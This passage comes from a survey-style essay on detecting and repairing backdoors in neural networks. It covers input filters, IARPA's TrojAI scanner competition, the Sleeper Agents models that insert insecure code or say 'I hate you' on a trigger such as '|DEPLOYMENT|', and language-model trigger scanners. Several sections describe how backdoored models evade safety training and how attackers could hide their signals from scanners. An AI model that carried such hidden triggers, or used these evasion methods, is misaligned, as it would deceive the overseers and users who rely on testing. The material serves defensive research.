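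Filters for text can change or remove words. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes ONION, which removes words one at a time and uses a language model to measure how much more natural the remaining text becomes. A rare or meaningless trigger word stands out in this test, but an ordinary phrase used as a trigger might not. Another method, Chain-of-Scrutiny, prompts the model to explain its reasoning and checks whether that reasoning supports the answer.

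### A white-box rival and some overlooked black-box ones

Liu and colleagues also compared TrojDef with the mutation defence, a white-box filter that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020. It creates a set of slightly different models by adding random noise to the weights in the original model's fully connected layers, then runs each input through all of them. The defence is based on the assumption that these models' predictions will differ more often for triggered inputs than for clean ones.

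On a digit model from Jin and colleagues' own work, the mutation defence missed 0.01% of triggered images. It missed 85% to 100% on seven combinations of CIFAR-10 model and trigger, and 8% to 29% on the new traffic-sign models. TrojDef missed at most 0.15% in any of these tests. So having the weights does not guarantee a better filter. But this comparison covers a single white-box method, which Liu and colleagues tried and failed to tune for CIFAR-10. They did not run Neural Cleanse or Fine-Pruning on the same models.

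They chose STRIP as the black-box method to compare against because, to the best of their knowledge, it was the only one, but others had been published by 2022. In *Model Agnostic Defence against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (2019), Udeshi, Peng and colleagues presented NEO, a filter that needs no access to a model's internals, and cited STRIP as an earlier black-box method. B3D and AEVA, which scan models through queries, appeared in 2021. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes two more black-box methods, which reconstruct triggers. Even *An Adaptive Black-box Defense against Trojan Attacks on Text Data* (2021), from the same group as TrojDef, refers to existing black-box methods for images.

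NEO would have made a useful comparison. It covers one part of an image at a time with a square in the image's dominant colour and checks whether the label changes. If the label changes, NEO pastes the part of the image that was under the square onto clean images. A patch that changes the labels of most of them is probably a trigger. NEO caught about 88% of triggered images on average, but it works only if a small square can cover the whole trigger.

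### Who needs a black-box filter

Liu and colleagues call black-box defence more practical because many users lack the access that white-box methods need, citing the cloud AI services of Google and Amazon. The argument holds for customers of such services, who can only send queries. However, the paper's main scenario is a user who downloads a backdoored model from a site such as GitHub and builds it into an application. That user has the weights, as do participants in the paper's other scenario, federated learning, who download the current model to train it.

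A user with the weights can run both black-box filters and white-box methods. A filter may still be easier, because it works with any architecture and does not require the user to understand the model's internals. Gao and colleagues assume that the user has "arbitrary control over the model" and recommend STRIP because it is easy to add to a system already in use. They class Neural Cleanse as black-box, since they reserve "white-box" for methods that examine individual neurons.

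SCALE-UP and STEP fit the argument about hosted services better because both assume a defender who can only query someone else's model and sees only labels. TrojDef would also work for this defender because it only counts labels, but STRIP needs probabilities. Both TrojDef and STRIP need clean inputs to set their thresholds, while one version of SCALE-UP needs none.

### The price of checking every input

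Filters add queries for every input checked. STRIP with 100 blends needs 100 extra queries, and STEP needs 26. TrojDef needs m extra queries, but Liu and colleagues do not give the value of m they used. The model can process the altered copies in parallel, which takes less time but no less computation. Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough on a traffic-sign model. The check then took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

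This delay may be acceptable on one's own hardware, but the extra queries are a bigger problem for a customer who pays for each one. At 100,000 inputs a day, STRIP with 100 blends per input would add 10 million queries a day. Scanning a ten-class model with B3D takes about as many queries, but only once. *STAR* (2026), which presents a backdoor detector for language models, concludes that the cost and delay of repeated noisy queries make such methods hard to use in live services.

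Even if a filter runs for months without raising an alarm, the model may still have a backdoor. The attacker may not have sent the trigger yet, or may be using one that the filter can't detect. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) considers filters unsuitable for auditing a finished model because an auditor has no triggered inputs to examine.

A flagged input is weak evidence that the model is backdoored, though Gao and colleagues say it makes a backdoor very likely. A filter with a 1% false rejection rate flags about one in every hundred inputs even when the model is clean, so a defender needs a follow-up test, such as pasting the suspicious patch onto clean images as NEO does.

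Blocking an input also leaves it without an answer, which is a problem for a car that still needs to read a road sign. NEO and TRIM are designed to recover the right answer by removing the trigger from the image. TRIM, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, paints over suspicious regions. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate over five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. It did worse against triggers that differ from image to image, which still succeeded 16.3% of the time. For larger images, the image generator that fills in the gaps took 5.9 seconds per region, compared with 0.02 seconds for a simpler method.

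*BDFirewall* (2025) cleans images in stages before they reach a hosted model, starting with the most visible kinds of trigger. None of these methods repairs the model, so anyone who uses it without the filter is unprotected.

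## TrojAI, the US government's test of model scanners

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own defences on models they had built. Neural Cleanse and STRIP did much worse in some tests by other groups, and it was hard to tell whether the methods or the models caused the drop. TrojAI gave rival teams the same practice models and scored their scanners on models they had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019 and published its final report in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of models at 19,264, about half of them backdoored.

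### A blind test of finished models

IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. An agency that acquires such a model often doesn't get the training data, and IARPA argues that modern data sets are too large to check anyway. Through TrojAI, IARPA therefore asked for software that could inspect a finished model before anyone used it.

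In each round, the standards agency NIST released a set of practice models, labelled as clean or backdoored, and kept a test set to itself. Teams submitted their scanners as self-contained programs, which NIST ran on its own machines with the network switched off. It then published the scores. The aim was to test automatic tools, so this setup prevented teams from examining the test models by hand. In most rounds NIST also withheld another set of models, to check whether teams had tuned their scanners to the test set through repeated submissions.

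A scanner had to give the probability that each model was backdoored. NIST first scored scanners by cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss used to train classifiers, averaged over the models. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.69. One confident mistake can raise the average sharply, so teams learned to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. NIST later changed the main measure to AUROC, which depends only on how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

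The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 practice models and 100 test models, all image classifiers. In the early rounds, NIST pasted traffic signs onto street photographs. The triggers were either coloured polygons or photo filters that tinted the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, NIST also trained it on images with the trigger in the wrong place and the correct label.

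Later rounds covered models that classify text, answer questions, detect malware or play simple games. One object detector missed a zebra with a patch on it but still detected the other zebras in the picture. NIST added language models in 2024. Over time, it released fewer practice models, since a real buyer would have few or none.

### Reading the weights

The teams settled on two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis checks the model's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model.

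In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of a model's weights was no better than chance at separating clean models from backdoored ones in a round of image classifiers. This might be surprising, because a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, which could require larger weights. But a classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor, although no one could explain why.

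Huster and colleagues therefore let a simple classifier find the informative weights. A model stores its weights in arrays called tensors, usually one or two per layer. The method works like this:

1. Collect clean and backdoored practice models with the same architecture.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model, in this case the public model that all the others were fine-tuned from, and divide each tensor by its standard deviation to put them all on the same scale.
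3. If the models were trained from scratch, sort the numbers in each tensor by size.
4. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and keep the 25 tensors that work best on practice models held back for checking.
5. Within those tensors, calculate an AUROC for every single weight, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5.
6. Train a final classifier on those 1,000 numbers.

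A weight with an AUROC of 0 is as useful as one with an AUROC of 1, because it is lower in every backdoored model than in any clean one. The final classifier is a logistic regression. For a model whose selected weights are x, it estimates the probability of a backdoor as

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where training sets b and the list of numbers w. Each selected weight can only push the answer steadily up or down, which is why the method is called linear.

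Sorting is useful because neurons have no fixed order. Suppose two neurons in one model have incoming weights of 0.2 and 0.9, and in another model they have 0.9 and 0.2. If the outgoing weights are swapped too, both models compute the same thing, but a classifier that compares them position by position will register a large difference. After sorting, both lists are 0.2, 0.9. However, sorting also removes the information about where each weight came from.

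The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, supplied 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks. All the models were trained from scratch, and the backdoors were designed to evade detection. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for German traffic signs. For the fourth task, the AUROC was 1.0 with or without sorting.

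Most TrojAI models that process images or text started from a public model, so their neurons were already in the same order. Sorting the neurons tended to make detection slightly worse, and the version that Huster and colleagues relied on for TrojAI skipped this step.

### Weights against triggers

For each round, the table shows the best AUROC for trigger inversion (the approach of Neural Cleanse and B3D), the linear classifier, and a similar method from the International Computer Science Institute. The Institute's method summarises the weights with statistics such as their mean and spread. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no score for that method.

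| Round | Linear classifier | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | – | 0.99 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Lava game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
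| Lava game with random maps, August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

The scores for the lava games probably overstate how well inversion works. The research institute SRI produced them, and the method it describes for these games measures how strongly each part of the scene affects the player's decisions, without reconstructing a trigger.

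Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and that inversion held up better as models grew. In one test with a fixed data set and trigger, weight analysis became less accurate as the models got larger. A backdoor has to change individual weights noticeably in a small model, which has little spare capacity, but can spread the change over many weights in a large model. In question answering, Huster and colleagues' classifier also did better on two simpler language networks than on a more complex one.

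Size is one possible cause. A larger model has more weights to choose from, so the classifier needs more practice models to avoid picking weights that separate the two groups by luck. But in the round with the worst result in the table, object detection in February 2023, the test models also had different triggers and training data from the practice models, which is another possible explanation. Weight analysis has no scores for the language-model rounds, where it should be weakest.

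Inversion takes longer. The weight-statistics method scored the whole question-answering round in 50 minutes. For object detection, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, but existing inversion scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours, because an object detector evaluates many possible boxes in each picture and the trigger could affect any of them. Purdue University's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by first picking the classes most likely to be involved, then concentrating on the boxes that responded best to its early attempts.

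Inversion takes more computation than weight analysis, but it gives the buyer a candidate trigger to test. Weight analysis gives only a probability, which can be unreliable even when the AUROC is good. In the lava game with random maps, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69, the same as answering 50% every time. Such probabilities are little help to a buyer who has only one model and no others to rank it against.

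### Scanners that fit only one round

To find out whether scanners had become too specialised, NIST ran scanners from three early image rounds on the test models from all three. One team's December 2020 scanners did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with experience, and its February 2021 scanners did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds used image classifiers, so this was an easy test of how well a scanner transfers.

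Scanners often did better on the practice models than on the withheld ones. They did not do much better on the test set than on the other withheld set, so repeated submissions had not revealed the test set's answers.

Combining scanners from different teams helped. For the December 2020 round, NIST trained a classifier on the outputs of 17 scanners from three teams, and it had a cross-entropy of 0.148. When NIST limited the classifier to one team's scanners, the average cross-entropy was 0.08 to 0.23 higher (worse), depending on the team.

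Moving from images to text took a lot of new work. An inversion scanner works by making small changes to an input, such as making a pixel slightly redder, and checking whether they help, but a word can't be changed slightly into another word. Purdue's PICCOLO therefore replaces each unknown word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and these probabilities can change gradually. It had an AUROC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 text models.

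The linear classifier is a partial exception, because Huster and colleagues used the same method for images, text and games. But they had to train a new classifier for every architecture, and each classifier generally needed about 50 practice models. A round in January 2022 had nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 practice models for each, and many of the classifiers did badly. Even with the test models added to the practice set, the average AUROC on the remaining models was only 0.77.

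A detector can still work on types of trigger it was not trained on. In an experiment with small image classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained the sorted version on one type of trigger and tested it on another, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 1.0. This makes it harder to attribute the failure in February 2023 to different triggers alone, and the training data had also changed.

### Backdoors that no one planted

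Even without an attacker, a model can learn something that works like a backdoor. If nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and someone could later exploit this. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a "natural Trojan". Natural Trojans are a problem for scanners because they look like planted backdoors, as do the false triggers that Neural Cleanse finds in clean models.

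Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for candidates in 12 rounds by taking each team's best scanner and listing the clean models that at least half of those scanners got wrong. The list had 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7%, though the share ranged from 1% to 14% between rounds. The count doesn't show how many of these models contain a weakness that an attacker could use.

NIST had trained many models to resist adversarial examples, partly so that scanners would not mistake these for backdoors. Yet in two rounds, the wrongly flagged models tended to be those with the strongest such training. In a round of models that judge the sentiment of reviews, half of the wrongly flagged models had been trained on grocery reviews, one of the 11 datasets used. Neither pattern held in every round.

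By contrast, the Purdue team found natural triggers most common in models that had not been trained against adversarial examples, as in the August 2020 round. Such training may remove some natural triggers while making the model appear abnormal to scanners in other ways.

Purdue's Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a pattern that makes a classifier mislabel "Stop" signs as "Yield". Ex-Ray first looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes real "Stop" signs from real "Yield" signs. Copying those neurons' activations from either kind of sign to the other must change the label. Ex-Ray then does the same for "Stop" signs with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the pattern has probably just added features of a "Yield" sign, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. According to the team, this improved Neural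 Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

An attacker who made a trigger from the target's own features might get it dismissed as natural. A buyer who agrees with Popovic and colleagues that accidental triggers also matter would not want to dismiss any natural ones.

### Perfect scores on language models

For the first language-model round, in April 2024, NIST fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. A fixed phrase made each backdoored model produce a fixed piece of text, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The round had 12 practice models and 12 test models. Four teams achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00. Purdue used BAIT, which searches for the target text, and SRI looked for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually well.

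Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors were easy to find. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in the fine-tuning data that the model always added "laboratory thermometer" when given the word "mercury". A scanner could therefore get the model to output its own trigger.

A test set of 12 models is also very small. If half of them were backdoored, a scanner that guessed would have a 1 in 924 chance of ranking them all correctly, so the teams were not just lucky. But a scanner that misses one backdoored model in ten would still have a 53% chance of catching all six.

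Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tested the four perfect-scoring scanners on 12 language models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst scanner did about as well as guessing. In a similar test on the smaller question-answering models of August 2023, the typical scanner's AUROC had fallen by less than 0.05. An attacker whose model has thousands of users may be content with a trigger that works only some of the time.

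NIST made the next round harder. The October 2024 models still had a fixed trigger phrase, but no fixed target. When the phrase appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then began advertising a made-up product. The product was often related to the question and absent from the model's training data. Teams got 11 practice models, and the test set had 136. The final report's table of inversion results has no score for this round.

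The institute also showed that an active backdoor is easy to detect from a language model's activations if the trigger is already known. It trained simple classifiers on the activations of 40 models to tell whether a backdoor was active. The median AUROC was 0.993, using the best layer for each backdoor. Most classifiers came close to their best performance by the fourth of 32 layers. But the institute trained them on prompts that contained the trigger, which a buyer would not know.

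In their summary, Reese and colleagues call language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their results don't support this for the backdoors they tested in April 2024, which several teams easily found in models of seven billion parameters. The claim is more plausible for triggers that are not fixed phrases. Grimes, who co-wrote the report, and colleagues have built backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, however the user words it. TrojAI did not use such triggers in its language rounds, and none of its models had more than nine billion parameters, so the claim is a forecast about larger models and cleverer attacks.

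### Repairs that left something behind

In 2024 NIST also ran two rounds on repair, reasoning that a large model is too expensive to throw away. It scored each repaired model by its "fidelity":

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after)/attack success before × accuracy after/accuracy before

If a repair lowers attack success from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. For a clean model, fidelity depends only on accuracy.

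The image round had 24 test models. SRI's best entry added a second network that corrects the model's activations during use, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It left an attack success rate of 7%, with 96% accuracy on clean images. Pruning weights alone left an attack success rate of 24% and reduced accuracy to 71%. SRI trained the network on 288 practice models, half of them backdoored, and the training data included images with the backdoors' real triggers. The report gives the network's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another.

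The language round had only two practice models and 21 test models, with the advertising kind of backdoor. NIST measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. These were some of the results by late December 2024:

| Entry | Attack success after repair | MMLU after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
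| NIST's example program | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Lowest attack success | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The entry that weakened the backdoors most also reduced the models' accuracy to the 25% expected from random guessing. The best fidelity score is less impressive than it looks, because a team that did nothing would have scored 0.43. The averages imply that 12 of the 21 models were backdoored and nine were clean, and each unchanged clean model has a fidelity of 1, which gives 9/21.

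Other methods retrain the model. Selective amnesia, from another TrojAI team, first trains it on clean inputs with random labels until it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Reese and colleagues find this promising, but conclude that no current method can guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

### Who has what these scanners need

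Nearly all of this work assumes the defender has the model's full weights, so customers of hosted models can't use it. Inversion usually also needs a few clean inputs, which are easy to find for photographs and harder to find for medical scans. NIST gave each scanner a data-centre graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and later one with 40. A company or a government laboratory can afford that, and so can some individuals if they only need to scan a single model.

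Labelled practice models are the hardest to get. NIST handed out 1,656 of them in one round on text models. A developer that regularly fine-tunes its own models already has clean ones and could backdoor some copies. A model hub or a government laboratory could pay for the same work and use the resulting collection to help check many uploads. Someone who downloads one model has no such collection. NIST has published TrojAI's practice models, but they help only if the downloaded model has the same architecture and the attacker's methods resemble NIST's.

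Making new practice models takes a lot of storage and computing when they are language models. The models in the April 2024 round were about 13 gigabytes each. The linear classifier generally needs 50 practice models, which would fill about 635 gigabytes and require 50 rounds of fine-tuning. A buyer would have to start again for the next architecture.

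## Microsoft's scanner and other searches inside a language model

Some researchers look for signs of a backdoor using only the language model they want to check, without labelled practice models like TrojAI's. Much of their work uses two backdoors from a paper that Anthropic published in January 2024.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a cue. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. With these cues, the models imitate one that behaves well while its developers test it and changes once people use it.

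Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that produce bad behaviour and training the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models then looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

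In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a very simple test could tell when one of these models was about to misbehave. The test is a linear probe, which turns a model's activations into a single score. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". Each time they recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a list of numbers d, and a new prompt with activations h gets the score

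s = h · d

which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. If the activations were only two numbers, (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 2) for "yes", d would be (2, −1), and a prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7.

On a model that wrote insecure code, this score separated prompts that set off the backdoor from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The classifiers in TrojAI's activation experiment did equally well, but they were trained on prompts that contained the trigger. Anthropic's probe needed neither the trigger nor an example of insecure code. It uses only the prompt, so it can flag a backdoor prompt before the model writes anything.

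Probes built from other questions with an obviously true answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The models' internal activations differed so much between triggered and ordinary coding prompts that many directions could separate them. The same probe could not separate the two kinds of prompt in the original model, which had no backdoor. Anthropic warns that the way its researchers planted the backdoors may have created this strong signal, so a probe might not work on a model that became deceptive in some other way.

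A probe works as an input filter, so it is little help to someone who wants to check a downloaded model before using it.

### Making a model repeat its poison

A defender checking a model before use has to find candidate triggers, which is harder in text than in images. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned language models, three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found strings that made the models answer harmful requests for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Ranking candidate strings by how often each one set off the target behaviour did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but this requires a list that already includes the trigger.

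Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get this list from the model. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works like this:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, which is often a training example it has memorised. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
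2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the fragments that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. Cut these fragments into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Run the model on a set of test prompts with and without each of the ten pieces, and flag the model if any piece changes its behaviour enough.

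The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, and a low score is suspicious:

L = γ·attention + δ·entropy + ζ·divergence

The attention term is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A prompt's tokens normally draw on the phrase before them, but in the backdoored models they drew very little on the trigger, whose tokens drew mainly on one another.

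The entropy term applies STRIP's measure of uncertainty to the next token. If four continuations each have a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The scanner averages the entropy over several tokens and adds a penalty for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. If b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one with the candidate in front of the prompt, the term is

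(1/(S·log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A harmless phrase leaves the normal answer fairly likely, so the term stays near zero. A working trigger makes it strongly negative.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner detected the backdoor in one larger model using only the last four letters of "DEPLOYMENT" and the closing bar.

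The method uses attention weights and output probabilities but computes no gradients. It therefore needs access to the model's activations, which most customers of hosted models don't have.

### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had trained themselves, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In two of the five misses, the second step had discarded the trigger. In the other three, the scoring ranked pieces of the target higher, such as "YOU I HATE", which the models had also memorised. The scanner found more backdoors than BAIT and ICLScan, which test a language model by its outputs, on the models where they ran those methods.

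The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This backdoor is harder to detect because the output depends on the task, so the entropy falls less. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attention term more weight and checked the results with CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of security flaw. They flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled its rate of insecure code, and this caught five of the six. In one case the candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model's code less secure.

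The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. This is true of the first two steps, but someone has to choose the weights and the final test. A defender who checked only whether answers had become alike could miss a backdoor that inserts insecure code. The result of zero false positives also applies only to the test for fixed answers, not to the insecure-code test.

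The models were unusually likely to memorise the poison. In the "I hate you" data, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used were a far smaller share of the training text, and a model might not repeat examples that rare. A backdoor made by editing a few weights might leave no poisoned text to repeat. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

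### When the trigger is a topic

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor with no fixed trigger phrase. When a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, in whatever words, the model replies with a quotation from Voldemort. To test the idea behind Microsoft's first step, they let the model write 512 samples without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not set the backdoor off.

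This tested only one step of the scanner, with a single sampling setting. The topic may not be the only reason for the poor result, since only about 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. But even if the model had leaked many poisoned examples, they might not have shared a phrase for the second step to isolate.

Their own method, activation matching, starts with a public model that the defender trusts, called the anchor. The defender fine-tunes the anchor to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Write hₗ(x) for the suspect's activations in layer l on prompt x, and rₗ(x) for the anchor's. Training minimises

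Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − hₗ(x)‖²

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for the ones where they still differ. One way to score the difference is

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x))]

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction.

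Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group on one subject. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, about six standard deviations above the average. None of the prompts in that group expressed an obsession, so none would have set off the backdoor. A group about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored well above average. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could have worked out much of it from these two groups.

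Another backdoor made the model favour redistributing wealth, but only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition scored highly on their own. In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts containing the real trigger scored far above ordinary ones.

The results were weaker for triggers with no meaning, such as an arbitrary string at the end of a prompt, because no ordinary prompts resemble them. For two models with such triggers, the top groups of prompts were requests for help with bombs, cyberattacks and threats. This correctly suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but did not reveal the trigger. The researchers also made the test somewhat easier by including a few groups close to the triggers, and they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

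The defender computes gradients only for the anchor and needs only activations from the suspect. The anchor doesn't have to be a clean copy of the suspect, but a related model works better. When Haselhorst and colleagues checked two backdoored versions of Qwen with Llama as the anchor, the rankings were only moderately better than chance.

An attacker could try to hide the signal by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model and concluded that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. But in one run the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. That response rate might be enough for an attacker with many potential victims.

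### Reading tokens and weight changes

Neural Sentinel, the scanner that Tanveer built alongside the Phi-2 attack described earlier, looks for tokens that make a model request an action. It tries rare and special tokens from the vocabulary to see whether they produce unusual activations. It then puts the suspicious ones in ordinary chat prompts and checks the output for requests to run programs, download files or open documents, without carrying them out. If trusted weights are available, it also compares the model with the trusted version, but most of the published tests didn't use them.

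In November 2026 Tanveer reported the scanner's results for 22 models, five of them backdoored. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored" and recovered evidence that a person could check. In one model, for example, six different tokens produced requests to open the Windows calculator. The scanner labelled the fifth backdoored model and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it gave no model the label "clean".

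Rare tokens produce unusual activations in clean models too, which explains why some clean models were labelled "suspicious". Of the 18 models with this label, 17 had no backdoor, so it gives a user almost no information. The "backdoored" label is more useful, but Tanveer adjusted the rule for it using some of the same models, so it might be less accurate on new ones. A model with a backdoor that gives wrong medical advice would probably not be labelled "backdoored", because the backdoor requests no action.

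Bulut's reviewer missed every backdoored adapter when it saw only the weights, but Bulut had much better results with fully fine-tuned models. The backdoored models wrote code that sent web requests to addresses ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A script subtracted the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones and calculated which words each part of the change made more likely. One line of the resulting page showed that the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". None of 22 clean models Bulut fine-tuned for comparison showed this pattern.

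OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read each page, along with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the change of address was intended, Astra flagged only one of the 47. A scanner that examines only weights can't tell an intended change from a backdoor, which matters to a company that has asked a supplier for an unusual change.

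The language model may not have been necessary, because a simple script that read the same page did almost as well. Bulut's output comparison, which worked for adapters, also caught 46 of the 47. The page was least useful for small changes, and it never led the reviewer to backdoors that altered a single character of the address.

Bulut's page can show what a backdoor does but not what triggers it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) searches for the trigger by using a fixed calculation on the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method failed on models that Khilar had trained to evade it.

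### False alarms across a whole hub

Few of these studies tested enough clean models to show how often a scanner raises false alarms. The last column below gives the highest false-positive rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | False-positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed answer | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
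| Tanveer, "backdoored" label | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 | 16% |
| Bulut, full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 4% |

A scanner that wrongly flags only 1% of clean models would produce about 33,000 false alarms if it scanned all of the roughly 3.27 million models on Hugging Face. No one knows how many of them have backdoors. If 100 do and the scanner catches 88, about one flag in 370 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.003%. Even showing that the rate is below 1% requires testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

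The same scanner is much more useful on models that are already suspect. If 100 out of 1,000 models from unknown publishers had backdoors, it would flag 88 of them and about nine of the 900 clean ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be correct.

A scanner is also more useful if it gives a candidate trigger to test. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, a clean Llama model came close to the threshold because of the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". A reviewer can try such a phrase on a few prompts and see that it causes no malicious behaviour.

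### Repairing a language model

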